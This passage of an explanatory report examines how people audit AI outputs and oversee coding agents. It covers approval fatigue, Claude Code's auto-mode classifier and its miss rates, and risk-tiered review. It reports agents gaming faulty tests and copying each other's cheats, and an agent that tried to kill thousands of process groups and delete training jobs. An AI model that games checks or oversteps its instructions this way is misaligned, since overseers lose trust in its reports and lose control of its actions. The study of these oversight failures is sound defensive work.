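Planted faults also change how people search, because they make faults seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. One in ten ordinary displays contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a T to every 250 ordinary ones raised the overall share to one in four. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no detectable rise in false alarms.

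When students had to look for both Ts and Os but the researchers planted only one of the two, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked at about the same number of letters as before but looked first at those resembling the target planted most often, which may explain why the benefit did not extend to other targets.

Real faults are more varied than letters, so these results may not carry over exactly. But they suggest that if a service plants only typing errors in draft messages, it may train its reviewers to find typing errors without helping them find missing warnings. Reusing real faults from earlier audits is one way to get realistic and varied examples. The service also has to remove every planted fault before the output reaches a user.

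Planting faults can itself improve detection, so the hit rate may apply only while planting continues. Telling reviewers immediately whether they caught a planted fault may also improve detection. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, planted targets improved detection even without feedback, but students who received feedback found more targets overall (75% against 68%).

### Drift after updates

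An audit's result may no longer hold after the AI or the cases it receives change, and reviewers often cannot see these changes.

Audit results go out of date even when an update improves the model. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the software used in MASAI, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The old version gave a high risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the new version to 93.5%. The number of these cancers without a high score fell from 95 to 48. A service that upgraded would therefore have about half as many of them in its low-risk group, and an audit of the old version would overstate the new version's miss rate.

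The AI's results can also change when the AI itself has not. At a Scottish screening service, an upgrade to the mammography machines' software roughly tripled the share of women whom an AI system would have recalled. The monthly rate was 8% to 13% before the upgrade and 24% to 39% after it. The human first readers' recall rate stayed in much the same range.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found similar differences between makes of machine in a Swiss programme (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). With the same threshold for every machine, the AI flagged 23.5% of mammograms from a Siemens machine but only 5.0% from a Philips one. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips images, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens images. With a separate threshold for the Philips machine, it still missed eight of the 33. One of the screening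 sites changed its machine during the study, so a service could face this problem just by buying new equipment.

The easiest warning sign to monitor is a change in the share of cases that the AI flags, which a service can track daily without any human checks. In Scotland, it would have revealed the problem quickly. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI went into trial use at 12 NHS sites, the incoming data had also shifted and its developers had to reset the threshold. But the flagged share can stay the same while the AI starts to flag the wrong cases.

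Running each new version on a stored set of cases with known answers can catch that kind of error before the update goes live. Clauser's editorial, quoted by Hall, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients. Testing on such a set can detect changes in the software, but not changes in the cases that arrive later.

A continuing random audit can detect both kinds of change, though slowly. Suppose a service audits 50 unread outputs a day and investigates whenever auditors find two or more faults in a week. If an update raises the error rate of unread outputs from 0.1% to 1%, this rule has an 86% chance of raising an alarm within the first full week. It also raises a false alarm in about 5% of ordinary weeks. If there are 9,000 unread outputs a day, about 630 faulty ones will have gone out by the end of the first week after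 the update. A service that checks the running results daily needs a stricter rule, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

After a major update, the count for the rule of three has to start again. At 50 audits a day, a service that updates its AI every month can audit only about 1,500 outputs from each version. Even if none of those audits found an error, the service could not show that the error rate was below 0.2%. Reaching 0.1% within the month would take 100 audits a day, a fifth of its review budget.

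## Reviewing the work of software agents

A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and testing the result, with little human direction. Agents can produce far more than their users have time to read. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

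Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the delays in the agents' sessions came from waiting for a person. But *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the company's report does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If an idle agent does little harm to the business, a queue of waiting agents is not in itself a reason to review faster.

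### What developers check and skip

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents. Twelve used agents daily, and twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company. The study relies on the developers' own accounts, since the researchers did not watch them work.

Developers put in much of their effort before the agent writes any code. They list files that it must never delete, agree a plan with it and split the work into small pieces that they can test separately. Once the agent starts, they mostly leave it alone. Most never read its reasoning as it worked, and some relied on cues such as an unusually long run to spot problems. The reasoning would have been an unreliable guide anyway. One developer said that about 10% of the time, the agent is wrong about why it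 did something yet sounds very confident.

Developers put most of their checking into the finished code, and they vary it with the stakes. One read and approved every line that would become part of a larger system. Another let the agent do as it liked on a demo, where a fault would cost little. To save time, they also relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the plan was good, the agent's work is probably good.
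- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick skim will reveal any problems.
- In unfamiliar territory, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

The first two rules give the reviewer less to read, but they fail when the plan or the tests do not match what the user needs. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which code that passed automatic tests was often still unfit for use. Tests are especially weak evidence if the agent wrote them, because the same misunderstanding of the request may affect both the code and the tests.

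The last rule means that reviewers give the least scrutiny to code they know little about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that each line looked plausible. The value-per-minute rule partly supports this light scrutiny, since a reviewer who cannot recognise a fault gains little by reading longer. But it also implies that someone who knows the language should do the review.

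The developers in the study gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may be why they felt able to skip watching the agents work. Anthropic now promotes leaving agents to run for hours on large tasks, where a skim at the end would cover much less of the work.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, another AI company, considers approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

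Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

If 97% of requests are safe, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out how many dangerous requests people catch, someone has to plant some, as airports do with images of weapons.

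Anthropic tested this by having 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, a feature in which an AI classifier decides whether to allow each action. The counts below are calculated from the published totals.

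| Dangerous commands | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

Testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). If a tester had also checked every command that auto mode allowed, only six more would have been blocked, for a total of 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to overlook the same commands. People likewise did worse on the Serengeti photographs that the AI got wrong.

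Fatigue within a session explains only part of the testers' poor performance. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so even early on they approved about five out of six. Perhaps they brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work. They also had no files of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than on a real project. Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

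### The case for fewer requests

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that constantly approving agents' requests makes people worse at overseeing them. Someone who only approves requests loses track of what the agent is doing and, over time, may lose the skills needed to spot its mistakes. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

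Their paper argues a position and reports no experiment. Its evidence that people lose skills comes largely from other kinds of automation and AI use, so applying it to people who approve agents' actions is partly an inference. The researchers consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a page of search results is much easier than following an agent through a long series of actions.

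Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to treat expert attention as scarce and save it for decisions that need judgement. An organisation can set limits within which the agent acts alone, and let software check anything that follows a fixed rule. The agent can finish a unit of work and present all its changes together, so the reviewer sees how they relate. Managers could detect fading attention by planting errors or by watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance.

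Sending people more requests can, in principle, make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. The simulation used 125 actions, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should have been blocked. When the system sent all 125 to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions went ahead without review.

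This result depends on the assumed decline, which Turan did not measure in real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse over a session, but they started at 17%, not 100%. Fewer requests would have helped them only a little, unless the remaining ones were also easier to judge.

Users seem to think harder about some kinds of request than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. A plan covers many actions at once, and users probably have opinions about what it proposes. Many of the rejections must reflect a preference for a different design, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch dangers. Still, a minute spent reviewing a plan seems more likely to change what the agent does than a minute spent on single permission requests.

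### Sorting actions by the damage they could do

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers before anyone, human or machine, examines them closely.

| Kind of action | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files, or anything the user has specifically allowed | Goes ahead |
| Editing files inside the project | Goes ahead, because developers can see and undo the change later |
| Everything else, including most commands and web access | The AI classifier decides |

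The first two tiers resemble rule-out in screening, but they depend mainly on how much harm an action could do, not on a prediction that it is sound. An edit inside the project may well contain a bug, but it goes ahead because someone can still catch the bug and reverse the edit.

In the third tier, a quick check blocks anything doubtful and a slower check reviews what the first one blocked. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, adding the slower check raised the share missed from about 7% to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Arbitration in breast screening involves a similar trade-off.

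A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. The system goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which directs human attention to sessions with repeated problems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Results from real use also favour auto mode, but less convincingly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also exclude harm in sessions that the software did not flag, which is another case of verification bias.

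These results all concern whether an action may run, not whether the finished code is correct. People usually judge correctness when they review a pull request, a proposed set of changes to shared code. Risk-tiered code review applies the same idea at this stage, giving a change to a payment system more scrutiny than a change to a demo. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already do this informally. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but checks each step himself when the work affects other teams. Neither account measures how many faults get through at each level of scrutiny, so neither shows how much scrutiny should differ between tiers.

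### Where the medical comparison weakens

Screening programmes eventually learn about many of their misses from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but software has no such follow-up. A crash may reveal a bug, but a leaked password or a wrong figure in a report may never come to light. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become overloaded long before any visible failure. An organisation could partly substitute for this follow-up by tracing each incident back to the check that should have caught it, but it would still need random audits to find faults that cause no incident.

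Auditors may also disagree about what counts as a fault. A biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer, but Relins and Birks point out that open-ended text has no agreed standard of correctness. A report can mislead by leaving something out, even if every statement in it is true. Turan had an AI model judge the same 125 actions while playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer classed 45 as safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might agree more closely, but an organisation should still write down what counts as a fault before it compares error rates.

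Agents' outputs also have no standard size. Most mammograms have four images, so the number of examinations is a fair guide to the work involved. But a code change can be one line or thousands, and Naito gives the example of patent applications, which may have three claims and ten pages or 50 claims and 120 pages. A review budget measured in minutes accounts for this variation, but it should also allow for repeat reviews, because several developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to reread the code each time the agent fixed something.

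A missed cancer harms one patient, but one bad command can affect every customer of a company. Suppose 10,000 actions include 100 faults. Ninety-nine of them cost £10 each to repair, and the other deletes a database at a cost of £1 million. A reviewer who catches only the 99 small faults has a sensitivity of 99% but has prevented only 0.1% of the harm. A random audit of 500 actions has a 5% chance of including the database deletion. This is a strong reason to sort actions by the worst damage they could do, even when that damage is unlikely. In one real case, auto mode blocked an agent at Anthropic that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

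Faster review can also increase the amount of work to review, because agents can produce more. In breast screening, faster reading does not create more mammograms, because the programme invites a fixed population of women. Teams and companies that use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, although keener users may have been more likely to adopt it. If total code review time stays the same, 25% more pull requests leave 20% less time for each.

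Hiring more reviewers may not solve this for long. Naito shows that if the review workload grows at a constant annual rate, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which work exceeds capacity by

**ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate) years**

If output grows 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps pace with it for 2.6 years. Some code output is growing much faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, and a pace of 14 billion a year by mid-2026. At that rate, doubling the reviewers would keep pace for only about three months. The comparison is crude, because commits vary in size and many need no review, but it suggests that an organisation should decide how much agent output to accept as well as how to check it. Otherwise, the time saved by triage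 may go to checking more output.

### Errors that spread between agents

Agents that read each other's work can copy each other's faults, whereas one woman's cancer does not make her neighbour's more likely. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this with programming problems that each included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass it.

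In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from honest agents kept that share at 12%.

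A reviewer who finds one such fault should therefore check the agents that could see it. At the rates in the experiment, 50 checks of those agents would find about 22 cheats, compared with one in 50 checks of the others. This advice holds whether the neighbour caused the cheating or both agents were responding to the same faulty test.

After a reviewer finds a cheat, the best places to look for more are other work on the same task and later work in the same conversation. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the cheating did not spread to other tasks. In a separate experiment, Vaid gave agents a new problem within the same conversation. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

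Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading to other agents. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left them in the shared record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. The organisation should remove the faulty work from the record and repair the test. The risk varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a deliberate flaw, so rates in ordinary work could be very different.

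The estimate of the overall error rate must exclude extra checks made around a known fault. If 50 random checks find one fault and 50 follow-up checks find 22, combining them gives a rate of 23%, whereas the random sample alone gives 2%.

Clustering also makes some audits less informative than they look. Suppose an organisation audits 300 outputs and finds no faults. If it picked each one at random from all its outputs, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 1% on the fault rate. But if it audited ten outputs from each of 30 sessions, and faults tend to affect a whole session, it has in effect made only 30 checks, and the upper limit is about 10%.

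### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard the system. Most coding agents probably fall outside Article 14 unless they form part of a high-risk system.

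Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Article's only numerical rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by face recognition. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is a form of double reading. For everything else, the Article sets no minimum share of outputs to review and no minimum time for each. Naito points out that it presumes overseers have enough capacity to examine what they approve. Someone who approves every request unread would hardly be providing effective oversight, but Article 14 does not help an organisation that cannot read everything choose between looking briefly at every output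 and reading a tenth of them carefully.
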